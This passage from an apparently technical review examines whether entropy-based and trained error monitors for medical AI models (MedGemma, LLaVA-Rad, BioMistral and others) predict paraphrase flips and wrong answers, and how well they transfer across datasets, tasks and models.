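| LLaVA-Rad-7B | 0.905 (167 questions) | 0.83 (732 questions) |

These figures measure how well entropy predicts flips, not how well it finds errors. The AUROC for finding MedGemma's errors on PadChest was 0.862. The MIMIC-CXR test is the weaker of the two because the models had already seen some of its images, although the questions were new to them.

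GPT-5-mini wrote the rewordings for *PSF-Med* (2026), a benchmark from the same researchers. Clinicians audited a sample of the benchmark, but they individually reviewed rewordings for only 28 of the 861 PadChest questions. Some rewordings change what a "yes" means, as when "Is there a pneumothorax?" becomes "Can you rule out a pneumothorax?". With these excluded, the AUROC stayed between 0.823 and 0.827.

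The counts behind that check suggest that the flip rate also treats some contradictory answers as stable. Automatic rules labelled 750 of the 4,251 rewordings as changing the question in this way. With about five rewordings per question, those 750 must come from at least 150 or so questions, yet only 114 questions had a flip of any kind. Unless many of the labels are wrong, MedGemma sometimes gave the same answer to a question and its opposite.

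### Why the two architectures agree

With only two possible answers, entropy depends on a single number. Let m be the margin, the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". The probability of "yes" is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), and the entropy is:

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The slope of H with respect to p is ln[(1 − p) / p], which equals −m, and the slope of p with respect to m is p(1 − p). Multiplying them gives:

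dH/dm = −m p(1 − p).

The slope has the opposite sign to m, so entropy peaks at a margin of zero and falls as the margin grows in either direction. Ranking questions by entropy therefore gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by the size of the margin, whatever the architecture.

| Size of the margin | Probability of the chosen answer | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.582 |
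| 2 | 0.881 | 0.365 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.090 |

A rewording shifts the margin m by some amount δ, and the answer flips only if δ favours the other answer and is larger than m. If shifts are about the same size for all questions, those with small margins will flip more often, and these questions also have high entropy. For this reason alone, we would expect some agreement between MedGemma and LLaVA-Rad and an AUROC above 0.5 in the second model.

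The derivation doesn't determine how far above 0.5 the AUROC will be. If rewordings shift the margin by about 1 and margins range from 0 to 8, entropy will identify nearly all the answers that flip, but if the shifts are as large as the margins, it will predict flips poorly. The values of 0.823 and 0.83 therefore had to be measured, and the measurements cover only two models and one pair of datasets.

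Rewording a question can greatly shift the margin between yes and no. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) gives an example from MedGemma before fine-tuning. For one X-ray, "Is there pleural effusion?" had a margin of 8.75 in favour of yes, while "Is pleural fluid present?" had a margin of 0.625 in favour of no. The first answer had an entropy of about 0.002 nats, so any practical entropy threshold would have released it.

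### The misleading 0.95

Entropy was best at identifying LLaVA-Rad's flipped answers on PadChest before any fine-tuning, with an AUROC of 0.95. At that point, the model answered yes to 89.6% of the questions. A model that nearly always gives the same answer rarely flips, and the few answers that do flip are usually those it was least certain about, so entropy easily separates them from the rest.

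For example, suppose a model answers yes to all 1,000 questions, which makes it useless to a radiologist. On 980 of them, its margin is too large for any rewording to change the answer. The other 20 have margins near zero, and 10 of those answers flip when the question is reworded. Even if entropy doesn't separate these 10 from the other 10, its AUROC is 0.995, because each flipped answer has higher entropy than the 980 large-margin answers.

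Sadanandan and Behzadan make the same point and treat the fine-tuned LLaVA-Rad, at 0.83, as the proper comparison with MedGemma. Interpreting a flip AUROC requires the flip rate and the accuracy, just as interpreting an error AUROC requires the accuracy.

### Three versions of MedGemma and an ensemble

The team compared the original MedGemma with two kinds of LoRA fine-tuning. Targeted LoRA changes five of the model's 34 layers, and full LoRA changes all of them. The training uses pairs of wordings and a loss with two parts:

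Loss = ½ [KL(p ‖ p′) + KL(p′ ‖ p)] − ln p(y) − ln p′(y).

Here p and p′ are the model's yes/no probabilities for the two wordings, y is the correct answer, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The first part rewards consistency and the second rewards accuracy. In an experiment that trained the model with the first part alone, it learned to answer yes to everything, which is perfectly consistent but no better than chance.

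The ensemble averages the probabilities from five targeted adapters that differ only in their random seed. AURC in the table is the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among released answers averaged over all coverage levels.

| Version of MedGemma | MIMIC-CXR accuracy | MIMIC-CXR ECE | PadChest accuracy | PadChest ECE | PadChest AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.7% | 0.145 | 78.7% | 0.159 | 0.057 |
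| Targeted LoRA | 80.6% | 0.109 | 91.4% | 0.111 | 0.019 |
| Full LoRA | 84.2% | 0.129 | 66.2% | 0.269 | 0.362 |
| Ensemble of five | 85.7% | 0.092 | 72.6% | 0.078 | 0.130 |

The full LoRA results show that the ranking itself can fail to transfer. If entropy ranked answers at random, the AURC would roughly equal the overall error rate, which is 0.338 for full LoRA on PadChest. The AURC was higher, at 0.362, so low-entropy answers were wrong slightly more often than the rest. On MIMIC-CXR, the same model had an AURC of 0.065, well below its error rate of 0.158, so a test on American images would not have revealed the problem.

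Targeted LoRA kept a useful ranking, but at least 0.025 of its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.111 came from underconfidence, meaning answers that were right more often than their confidence implied. Overconfidence can contribute at most 0.086, because its contribution cannot exceed the error rate. Temperature scaling with labelled PadChest cases reduced the ECE to 0.036.

The ensemble had the best results on MIMIC-CXR but did much worse than one targeted adapter on PadChest. With errors limited to 5% of released answers, it could answer only 23.8% of the PadChest questions, compared with 88.5% for the adapter. Its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.751, compared with 0.862 for the adapter. The cause seems to be that the individual adapters varied more in accuracy on PadChest, from 52% to 92%, than on MIMIC-CXR, from 78% to 87%. If two adapters give the right answer a probability of 0.8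 and three give it 0.2, the average is 0.44, and the ensemble is wrong.

This spread also affects how to read the targeted LoRA results. The adapter with 91.4% accuracy on PadChest was close to the best of the five, but its 80.6% on MIMIC-CXR was in the lower half of their range. A developer with only American data would have no reason to choose it, and another seed could have produced a model that was right on barely half the Spanish cases.

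Entropy predicted flips about equally well across the five adapters (AUROC 0.828 ± 0.021), even though accuracy varied by 40 percentage points.

The team also tried MC Dropout, which runs the model ten times while randomly switching off small parts of the adapter. It matched the single pass on error detection (0.856) and on coverage at the 5% limit (88.4%), but took ten times as much computation. The dropout affected so little of the model that the ten runs were almost identical.

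### From rates to cases

With targeted LoRA, MedGemma got 8.6% of the 861 PadChest questions wrong, or about 74. If the monitor withholds the most uncertain fifth of the answers, the error rate on the remaining 689 falls to 3.3%, or about 23 errors.

| | All questions | Released | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 861 | 689 | 172 |
| Wrong answers | 74 | 23 | 51 |
| Answers that flip | 104 | 39 | 65 |

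The monitor catches about 69% of the errors and 62% of the flips. About three in ten withheld answers are wrong. Some answers are both flipped and wrong, so the number of withheld answers with neither problem could be between 56 and 107.

The 104 flips come from the 12.1% flip rate at which the paper's coverage results start. Elsewhere the paper gives 13.2%, or 114 flips. The lower figure matches the count excluding rewordings that reverse the question, so the two results probably use different definitions.

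### Stable answers that don't change without the image

A model can give stable, confident answers for the wrong reason. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested the same questions with and without the X-ray. They call an answer "Dangerous" if it stays the same under every rewording and when the X-ray is removed. Such an answer may come from the wording of the question and what the model learned about which findings are common.

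The next table covers the two original models and their fine-tuned versions. The columns headed "of stable answers" are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Flip rate, PadChest | Dangerous, PadChest | Of stable answers, PadChest | Dangerous, MIMIC-CXR | Of stable answers, MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | 81.7% | 9.1% | 49% | 25.5% | 45% |
| MedGemma, targeted LoRA | 43.5% | 53.8% | 95% | 58.2% | 73% |
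| MedGemma, full LoRA | 23.8% | 60.7% | 80% | 78.6% | 82% |
| LLaVA-Rad, original | 1.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 65.4% | 94% |
| LLaVA-Rad, LoRA | 25.4% | 44.7% | 60% | 56.4% | 72% |

Across the ten combinations of model and dataset, the flip rate and the Dangerous share correlate at −0.89. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that training for consistency can make models rely less on the image. But the correlation partly follows from the definitions, because only stable answers can be Dangerous. The original MedGemma flipped on 81.7% of the PadChest questions, so its Dangerous share could not have exceeded 18.3%.

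Looking only at stable answers removes that limit, and the pattern remains in MedGemma. Before fine-tuning, about half of MedGemma's stable answers stayed the same without the image, and both kinds of fine-tuning raised that share to at least 73% on both datasets. In LLaVA-Rad, fine-tuning lowered the share. Consistency training therefore doesn't always reduce a model's use of the image.

Other interventions may avoid the conflict. Researchers can split a model's internal activity into separate features, and *PSF-Med* identifies one in MedGemma that responds to how a question is framed. Limiting that feature reduced the flip rate by 31%, accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and the model's reliance on text. *PSF-Med* did not test how this affects calibration, so a monitor would need retesting after the change.

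Entropy does little to flag Dangerous answers. In pooled results from the five models on PadChest, these answers had lower average entropy than answers that changed both when the question was reworded and when the image was removed. This is partly because stable answers tend to have large margins, and large margins mean low entropy.

With the image, targeted LoRA answered one PadChest question correctly and another wrongly, but both answers had an entropy of 0.25 nats, so an entropy monitor would have treated them identically. Asked about an acute abnormality, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.07 with the image and 0.18 without it, and correctly answered no both times. Asked about infiltrates (hazy areas in the lung), it gave "yes" a probability of 0.07 with the image and 0.79 without it. Its answer with the image was no, which was wrong.

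### An unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignored the image

The text-only check needs one extra forward pass, but its result is easy to misread. Suppose a model answers every question correctly when it has the image and answers yes to every question when it doesn't. The correct answer is yes for 81% of the PadChest questions, so removing the image would leave 81% of the model's answers unchanged. If those answers also stayed the same when the questions were reworded, the check would label them all Dangerous, even though they are correct.

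Before fine-tuning, 98.5% of LLaVA-Rad's PadChest answers were Dangerous. Yet the image changed the model's probabilities in nearly every case, though rarely by enough to change the answer. The KL divergence between the probabilities with and without the image averaged 0.26 nats and was below 0.01 for only 0.5% of the questions. These changes may not have reflected the patient's condition, since the model's accuracy of 82.6% was barely above the 81% it would have scored by always answering yes.

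Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge this limit and ran two further tests. When they replaced each image with five random ones, 78% to 97% of the Dangerous answers stayed the same, compared with 26% to 77% of the answers that were stable under rewording but had changed without the image. When they replaced the X-ray with a black square, 97% to 100% of the Dangerous answers stayed the same. These results suggest that many of the answers depended little on the X-ray, but they are not conclusive, because another patient's image may show the same finding and showing a black square is similar to showing no image.

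A changed answer can also mislead. In a yes/no test, an answer that changes when the image is removed goes either from wrong to right or from right to wrong, so the accuracies reported for each group of answers also show how well the models did with text alone.

| Model, PadChest | Accuracy with the image | Accuracy without the image (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | 42.3% | 98% |
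| MedGemma, targeted LoRA | 71.7% | 98% |
| MedGemma, full LoRA | 41.5% | 62% |
| LLaVA-Rad, original | 82.6% | 82% |
| LLaVA-Rad, LoRA | 61.7% | 96% |

The original MedGemma was right on 42% of the questions with the X-ray and on 98% without it. Always answering yes would be right on 81%, so the wording of the questions must reveal most of the remaining answers. It would be strange for a working medical model to do so much worse with the X-rays, so something may have been wrong with the images it received.

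### Two sets of results for the same test

The accuracies in *Consistent but Dangerous* differ greatly from those in the current entropy paper, although both describe testing the same models on 861 PadChest questions. The accuracies in an earlier version of the entropy paper do agree with those in *Consistent but Dangerous*, apparently because both used the same runs.

| PadChest result | Earlier version | Current version |
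|---|---|---|
| Original MedGemma, accuracy | 42.3% | 78.7% |
| Original MedGemma, flip rate | 81.7% | 74% |
| Targeted LoRA, accuracy | 71.7% | 91.4% |
| Targeted LoRA, flip rate | 43.5% | 13.2% |
| Targeted LoRA, AUROC for errors | 0.743 | 0.862 |
| Targeted LoRA, AUROC for flips | 0.711 | 0.823 |
| Fine-tuned LLaVA-Rad, AUROC for flips | 0.706 | 0.83 |
| Targeted LoRA, coverage at 5% risk | 7.3% | 88.5% |

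The earlier version also reports an AUROC of 0.878 for fine-tuned LLaVA-Rad on MIMIC-CXR, which is not comparable with MedGemma's 0.711 on PadChest. On PadChest, the AUROCs of the two architectures differ by less than 0.01 within each version but rise by more than 0.11 from the earlier version to the later one.

The practical difference is larger than it looks from the AUROCs. With the most uncertain fifth of answers withheld, about 149 of the 689 released answers were wrong in the earlier results, compared with 23 in the current ones. A hospital that accepted an error rate of at most 5% could have automated about 63 of the 861 cases on the earlier results and about 762 on the current ones.

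Training loss can't be the main explanation, because the original MedGemma had no LoRA training and its accuracy still rose by 36 points. *Consistent but Dangerous* mentions only the consistency part of the loss used for targeted LoRA, but this description is probably incomplete. The earlier entropy paper reports the same accuracy and flip rate for targeted LoRA and describes the combined loss. Training on consistency alone had also made MedGemma answer yes to everything, which targeted LoRA did not do.

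A corrected answer key can't explain all the differences either. The original LLaVA-Rad answered yes to 99.3% of the PadChest questions in the earlier version and 89.6% in the current one, so the model's outputs changed as well as their scores. A new prompt or a new way of reading the logits could have changed the outputs, but it would probably have affected the MIMIC-CXR results too, and those barely moved. On MIMIC-CXR, targeted LoRA's AUROC for flips rose from 0.807 to 0.821 and its AURC fell from 0.062 to 0.060, even though the number of questions doubled from 98 to 196.

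The remaining possible cause is the conversion of the PadChest images. These files store each pixel at one of 65,536 brightness levels, but the models take images with only 256. In the current version, Sadanandan and Behzadan rescale the range between the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles of brightness before converting the files. *Consistent but Dangerous* describes no such step. A cruder conversion can turn most of an X-ray white or destroy its detail, and a model that finds no sign of disease in a ruined image tends to answer no. Most of the correct answers are yes, so this would explain why MedGemma did so much better without the images.

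No published source confirms this explanation. It also doesn't explain why the original MedGemma still flipped on 74% of the questions in the current version. Its flip rate was only 13.6% on a separate set of 250 PadChest questions, half with yes as the correct answer. The 861 questions come from a collection the researchers call a "flip bank". If they selected questions on which the original model was likely to flip, its rate would be high by design, and part of the drop after fine-tuning would be regression to the mean.

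SAIL Lab, which produced these papers, also runs a leaderboard that lists a flip rate of 8.3% for MedGemma-4B on MIMIC-CXR. That figure can't be compared directly with the flip rates in the papers, because they count flips differently. The leaderboard counts each pair of wordings separately, so one flip among five rewordings counts as 20%. The papers treat the whole question as unstable if any rewording flips the answer, so the same flip counts as 100%.

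If the early PadChest images were damaged, the Dangerous shares on PadChest, which range from 9.1% to 98.5%, are unreliable too. The MIMIC-CXR shares are better evidence because they don't depend on the PadChest image conversion and half the correct answers are "yes". They range from 25.5% to 78.6%, but each comes from only 98 or 78 questions. The share for targeted LoRA is 58.2%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 68%. The current entropy paper reports no text-only test, so the improved model's 91.4% accuracy doesn't establish how much it relies on the images.

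### The text-only check as part of a monitor

A hospital could run the text-only check on every case and send those with unchanged answers to a clinician. For targeted LoRA on the PadChest data in *Consistent but Dangerous*, this would have sent 72% of cases to clinicians and caught only 3% of the errors. Removing the image left 618 of the model's 861 answers unchanged, and only about eight of those were wrong, compared with about 236 of the other 243.

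Results on undamaged images might be less extreme, but a case-level filter would still have the same problem with a perfect X-ray reader, because its answers would often match what it would have guessed without the image. Comparing probabilities instead of answers would help somewhat. The KL divergence between a model's outputs with and without the image identified Dangerous answers with an AUROC of 0.76. However, those outputs also determine which answers count as Dangerous, so this result doesn't independently test whether the divergence measures how much the model used the image.

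The check is more informative about a model than about a single case. Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend flagging any model with a Dangerous share above 50%, but the perfect reader would fail that test on PadChest. A better test compares accuracy with and without the image, using questions where half of the correct answers for each finding are yes. A model given only the text should then score about 50%, and any benefit from the image will appear as higher accuracy.

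On the 250 balanced PadChest questions, the original MedGemma scored 66.4%, and a targeted adapter trained on 500 pairs of wordings scored 69.4%. The questions are balanced across the whole set but not within each finding, so their wording could still give some answers away. Both scores are well below the 91.4% that targeted LoRA reached on the flip bank. An entropy monitor on questions like these would have to find errors in nearly a third of the answers, compared with about one in twelve on the flip bank.

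## Do trained monitors transfer better than raw entropy?

Trained monitors usually detect errors better than raw entropy on data like their training data, but they can lose that entire advantage on a new task. A trained monitor is a small classifier fitted on answers labeled right or wrong. Some use output features, which are numbers calculated from the model's token probabilities, such as the entropy statistics in *Entropy Sentinel*. Others, called probes, use the model's hidden states, the thousands of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes and generates text.

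Both kinds are often a logistic regression:

P(correct) = σ(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + b), where the f's are the features, the w's are their fitted weights, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function.

If entropy is the only feature, fitting a monitor can't improve the ranking, because a negative weight keeps the order of the raw scores and a positive weight reverses it. Fitting can still help calibration by turning entropy into an estimated chance of being right. A trained monitor needs information beyond entropy to rank errors better.

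In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) estimated semantic entropy with less computation. They sampled several answers per question only for a training set, then fitted a linear probe on the model's hidden states to predict whether a question's semantic entropy would be high or low. The trained probe needs only a single pass, and training it requires no answer key because the labels are entropies. On general-knowledge and biomedical questions, these probes performed better on new datasets than probes trained to predict correctness. But semantic entropy probes, like semantic entropy itself, miss errors that the model repeats every time.

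### New datasets and new formats

In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 sets of features in the same simple probe, using general-domain questions. Three of their seven datasets have short-answer questions, two have yes-or-no questions and two have multiple-choice questions. They fitted a separate probe on each dataset and tested it on new questions from the same dataset, on another dataset with the same format, and on a dataset with a different format.

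On the same dataset, the best probes used hidden states or attention (the weight the model gives to earlier tokens when it computes the next one). Averaged over five models, these probes had AUROCs of up to 0.83, compared with 0.58 for a probe that used only entropy. The next table gives results on other datasets for one model, Qwen3-8B.

| Input to the probe | New dataset, same format | New format |
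|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio (attention to the prompt relative to the answer so far) | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Attention to the two preceding tokens | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Hidden states averaged over tokens and layers | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Internal variance (entropy and two measures of disagreement between layers) | 0.76 | 0.75 |
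| Entropy alone | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The lookback ratio lost the most, falling from first of the 19 on a new dataset with the same format to twelfth on a new format. Srey and colleagues suspect that attention and hidden states carry information specific to the task. This is plausible for the lookback ratio, because answering a question about a long passage in one word probably produces a different pattern of attention from answering a short trivia question, whether or not the answer is right. Internal variance lost almost nothing and rose from sixth place to first, probably because it consists of only three numbers and so can carry little detail about the training data.

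The probe on entropy alone was worse than chance in both conditions. Its single weight can only keep or reverse the order of the answers, so the weight must have had the wrong sign for many pairs of datasets. Srey and colleagues report the same instability in probes on two other single-number features, which sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders depending on the training data. They also applied a learned correction to the entropy before fitting the probe, which may have added to the problem. An untrained monitor would have avoided learning the wrong sign because it always ranks higher-entropy answers as more likely to be wrong.

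In a repeat of the test with Gemma 3 12B, hidden states and attention again lost most of their advantage on new formats. But the ranking of individual features changed substantially, and no feature was best in both models, so a developer can't pick the most robust feature from results on another model. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network generally lowered performance on new data.

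### Probes against raw entropy on factual claims

In a second experiment, Srey and colleagues compared trained probes with raw entropy, measured as average token entropy. Three models wrote short texts about people, books, cities and other subjects, and an AI judge marked each factual claim as right or wrong. One hidden-state probe was trained on 256 claims from a set of biographies. Other probes were trained on the seven question datasets, without any claims.

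| AUROC | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training biographies, raw entropy | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Training biographies, hidden-state probe fitted on biographies | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Eight other sets, raw entropy | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Eight other sets, hidden-state probe fitted on biographies | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Eight other sets, hidden-state probe fitted on the question datasets | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
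| Eight other sets, internal-variance probe fitted on the question datasets | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

In Qwen3-8B, the hidden-state probe beat raw entropy by 11 points on the set of biographies it was trained on but did 6 points worse than raw entropy on other subjects. In Llama 3.1 8B, it did worse than raw entropy even on the biographies. Part of the drop on other subjects may come from the grading, because the judge had reference texts for those biographies but not for the other subjects.

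The internal-variance probe did about as well as raw entropy. On the other subjects, the best trained monitor in each model beat raw entropy by less than one point, with standard errors of about one point. Semantic entropy from five samples scored between 0.63 and 0.67, so it offered no consistent advantage for the extra computation. These results give little reason to prefer a trained monitor to raw entropy for a new kind of text with no labelled examples.

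### Medical probes that fail on other questions

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on medical questions in *Readable but Not Controllable*. They used three models with extra medical training (BioMistral-7B, Meditron-7B and PMC-LLaMA-7B) and the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B. Two datasets contain exam questions (MedMCQA and MedQA), and two PubMedQA sets contain questions about research abstracts. Experts labelled one PubMedQA set, and software generated the other. The probe is a logistic regression that uses the activity of one layer's neurons, just after the model has read the question, to predict whether the answer will be wrong.

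The next table gives the AUROCs for BioMistral. Each row is a probe fitted on one dataset.

| Fitted on | Tested on MedMCQA | Tested on MedQA | Tested on PubMedQA, generated | Tested on PubMedQA, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | **0.72** | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| MedQA | 0.65 | **0.66** | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| PubMedQA, generated | 0.50 | 0.47 | **0.95** | 0.74 |
| PubMedQA, expert | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.76 | **0.87** |

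The probes scored 0.66 to 0.95 on the datasets they were trained on and 0.47 to 0.77 on the others. Probes trained on one exam still did better than chance on the other exam, and probes trained on one PubMedQA set did so on the other PubMedQA set. But the PubMedQA probes were close to chance on both exams.

Meditron's probes scored 0.58 to 0.94 on their own datasets and 0.49 to 0.82 on the others. Probes trained on one exam were near chance even on the other exam (0.51 and 0.53). Meditron got 74% of the MedQA questions wrong, about as many as it would by guessing randomly among four options. If a model is guessing, its hidden states before the answer can contain little information about whether the guess will be right, so there was hardly any signal to transfer.

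Llama 3.1 8B, which got only 29% of those questions wrong, is the better test. Its MedQA probe scored 0.82 on MedMCQA, compared with 0.86 for the probe fitted on MedMCQA. On MedQA, the MedMCQA probe scored 0.76, compared with 0.79 for the MedQA probe. Its PubMedQA probes still fell to between 0.54 and 0.59 on the exams. As in the general-domain study, changing the task lowered scores more than changing the dataset. A probe fitted on one hospital's exam-style questions may therefore work on another hospital's questions but fail when the first hospital starts using the model to read research papers.

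### A probe can learn which dataset a question comes from

Vankadaru and colleagues also fitted one probe per model on all four datasets combined. The probe outperformed raw token entropy by a wide margin in every model. But Meditron was wrong on 71% to 74% of the exam questions and only 5% of the generated PubMedQA questions, so a probe could score well just by detecting exam questions, as in the earlier example of two pooled clinics.

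As a check based on the published counts, the middle column of the next table gives the AUROC of a rule that scores each question only by its dataset's error rate.

| Model | Probe, datasets combined | Dataset error rate alone (calculated) | Raw token entropy, datasets combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
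| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The probe was barely better than this rule for Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, but well ahead of it for Llama 3.1 8B. The averages from the transfer tests are consistent with this pattern. PMC-LLaMA's probes had a mean AUROC of 0.67 on their own datasets and 0.50, or chance, on the others, while Llama 3.1 8B's probes averaged 0.86 and 0.69.

The same imbalance may explain why raw entropy scored far below chance in two of the models. If a model's entropy was higher on the PubMedQA questions, which it mostly got right, than on the exams, which it mostly got wrong, its correct answers would tend to look more uncertain than its wrong ones in the combined set. Entropy could still rank the answers within each dataset correctly. *Readable but Not Controllable* doesn't report entropy for each dataset separately, so it doesn't show whether a probe trained on one dataset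 still beats entropy on another.

### CHECK and planted errors

The main medical evidence for transfer comes from CHECK, a system that Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues built to detect false statements (*Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, 2025). One part compares answers with a database of clinical trials, and the other is a trained monitor that uses no database. The monitor runs each finished answer through five open models and records the probabilities they assign to its tokens. It uses these to calculate entropy and other features, including the KL divergence between the models' predictions. A combination of three standard classifiers then estimates the chance that the answer is false.

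The monitor was trained on Llama 3.3 70B's answers to 15 questions about each of 100 clinical trials. It had an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out answers about the trials and, apparently without refitting, 0.96 on a synthetic set of texts about diseases. If the second result holds for ordinary errors, it would be far better than any result in the studies of probes.

The way the researchers built both datasets may have made the task easier. In the trial data, Llama answered some questions with a summary of the trial and others with only its title, and the training examples came from these two conditions. With a summary, 97% of answers were factual and 0.3% were false, while with only a title, 38% were factual and 31% were false. (The rest were unclear.) A classifier could therefore do well by recognising answers written from a title, which are probably vaguer. Telling the two conditions apart would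 by itself give an AUROC of about 0.85 if the dataset contained every clearly labelled answer from both, which would match its reported mix of about 80% factual and 20% false.

The random split also allowed answers about the same trial to appear in both the training and test sets. This could have raised the 0.95 further, although it wouldn't affect the result on diseases.

In the disease texts, GPT-4o wrote correct paragraphs and then rewrote them with deliberate errors. These planted errors differ from a model's own mistakes, which are usually statements that the model rated as fairly probable and that other models trained on similar text may rate the same way. A statement that GPT-4o changed on purpose is more likely to have a low probability under all five models. A later test supports this concern. GPT-4o planted errors in answers from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations,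 and then judged whether each text contained an error. It was right 96.2% of the time without a trained monitor. The monitor reached 98.4%, but only after Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues refitted it on those data.

CHECK also had an AUROC of 0.95 for separating correct from incorrect options on MedQA. The incorrect options included some that no competent model would have chosen, so the figure doesn't measure how well the monitor finds a model's actual mistakes. A more relevant test ranked GPT-4o's answers by their estimated chance of being false. More than 96% of the answers in the safest 30% were right, compared with 70% to 87% in the riskiest 40%. The monitor therefore helps identify natural errors, though it separates them less cleanly than the planted ones.

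### A probe for vague questions

AU-Probe transferred even better, but it detects vague questions rather than wrong answers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) designed it in *Mind the Ambiguity* so that the system can ask the user for details before it answers. They had an AI model such as GPT-4o rewrite clear questions from three medical datasets so that information was missing or imprecise. They then trained a linear probe to distinguish the clear versions from the vague ones, using the hidden state at the last token of the question.

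Probes trained on MedQA questions had AUROCs of 0.86 to nearly 1.00 on questions from MedExQA, a dataset not used in training. On the same questions, mean token entropy had AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.60.

The probe may have learned to recognise the style of the rewrites rather than missing information, because the same rewriting instructions produced the vague questions in all three datasets. Researchers could test this by having the AI model also rewrite the clear questions without removing any information. A sharp fall in AUROC would show that the probe had been relying on style.

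Even if its signal is genuine, AU-Probe couldn't replace an error monitor, because a model can answer a clear question wrongly. Liu and colleagues did show that clarification helps, since accuracy rose by 5 to 18 percentage points when the software replaced the vague questions the probe flagged with clear versions. But the test contained only vague questions, so a system that always asked for clarification would probably have done at least as well.

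A monitor's ranking can transfer even when its calibration does not. In Qwen2.5-7B, AU-Probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on both MedQA and MedExQA questions, but its expected calibration error rose from 0.05 on MedQA to 0.25 on MedExQA.

These results may conflict less with those of Vankadaru and colleagues than they appear to from the AUROCs. The CHECK and AU-Probe tests that went furthest beyond the training data used errors or vagueness that an AI model had been instructed to produce, so the examples probably had much in common across datasets. Vankadaru and colleagues tested mistakes that the models made themselves, and the reasons for a mistake can differ between an anatomy question and a question about a research abstract. To learn whether CHECK transfers better than a probe, researchers would have to run both on the same natural errors.

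### Moving a monitor to another model

A probe has one weight for each number it takes from the model, so it works only if the new model supplies the same numbers in the same order. In the layers that Vankadaru and colleagues used, BioMistral has 14,336 neurons and Meditron has 11,008, so a probe with a weight for each of BioMistral's neurons can't run on Meditron.

The probe would run on Llama 3.1 8B, which also has 14,336 neurons per layer, but its score would be meaningless because the order of neurons is arbitrary. For example, if a probe gives two neurons weights of 2 and −1, and their activations are 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 1.7. If the two neurons swapped places, along with their connections, the model would give the same answers, but the probe's score would be −0.7. Separately trained models don't share an order of neurons. The most informative layer also varies, from layer 10 in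 PMC-LLaMA to layer 17 in BioMistral.

A probe has a better chance of transferring to a fine-tuned version of the same model, because that version has the same number of neurons and starts with them in the same order. The probe might still work after light fine-tuning, but none of these studies tests that.

Output features avoid the problem of size, since every language model produces token probabilities from which entropy can be calculated, but their scale can change between models. *BEACON* (2026) reports that 7 of its 31 features shifted more than threefold between Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Such a shift changes a monitor's ranking if it affects some features more than others.

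| | Feature A | Feature B | Sum on the old model | Sum on a model where A is three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Answer 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

A monitor that adds the two features ranks answer 1 as more doubtful on the old model and answer 2 as more doubtful on the new one.

*BEACON* proposes rescaling the features for each model but does not test this. A common method subtracts a feature's average on the new model and divides by its standard deviation there. This needs a sample of the new model's answers but no answer key, and it would restore the original order in the table. It can't repair a feature whose meaning has reversed, as happened with average negative log-likelihood in GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics problems. It can also hide a real difference between models. If the new model has higher entropy because it is worse at medicine,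 rescaling would make its typical answer look as safe as the old model's.

### Leaving the monitor on its own model

Developers can avoid both problems by keeping the monitor on the model it was fitted on and running the other model's answers through that model. Srey and colleagues tried this with factual claims. The next table gives mean AUROCs for internal-variance probes fitted on the question datasets and tested on the eight sets of subjects outside the training biographies.

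| Author of the text | Probe on the author's own signals | Probe on Qwen3-4B | Probe on the other large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.64 (Gemma 3 12B) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.62 (Qwen3-8B) |

Probes on signals from Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the three models, detected errors in text from the other two at least as well as probes on signals from the model that wrote the text. The choice of feature still mattered. When Gemma processed Qwen3-8B's text, a lookback-ratio probe fitted on the same question datasets scored 0.44, worse than chance.

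CHECK works the same way when it runs its open models on GPT-4o's answers. The approach is attractive for hospitals that use a closed model because they don't need that model's hidden states or token probabilities. But they would have to run at least one additional model, and the evidence for natural medical errors is limited to GPT-4o's exam answers.

None of these studies fits a monitor on one model and tests it unchanged on another model's entropies or hidden states. Refitting may not take much data. Srey and colleagues found that probes on Qwen3-8B reached a useful AUROC with about 128 to 256 labelled answers, and that the strongest features improved only modestly with more. Those probes were trained and tested on the same general-domain dataset, and a hospital would need labelled answers for each clinical task.

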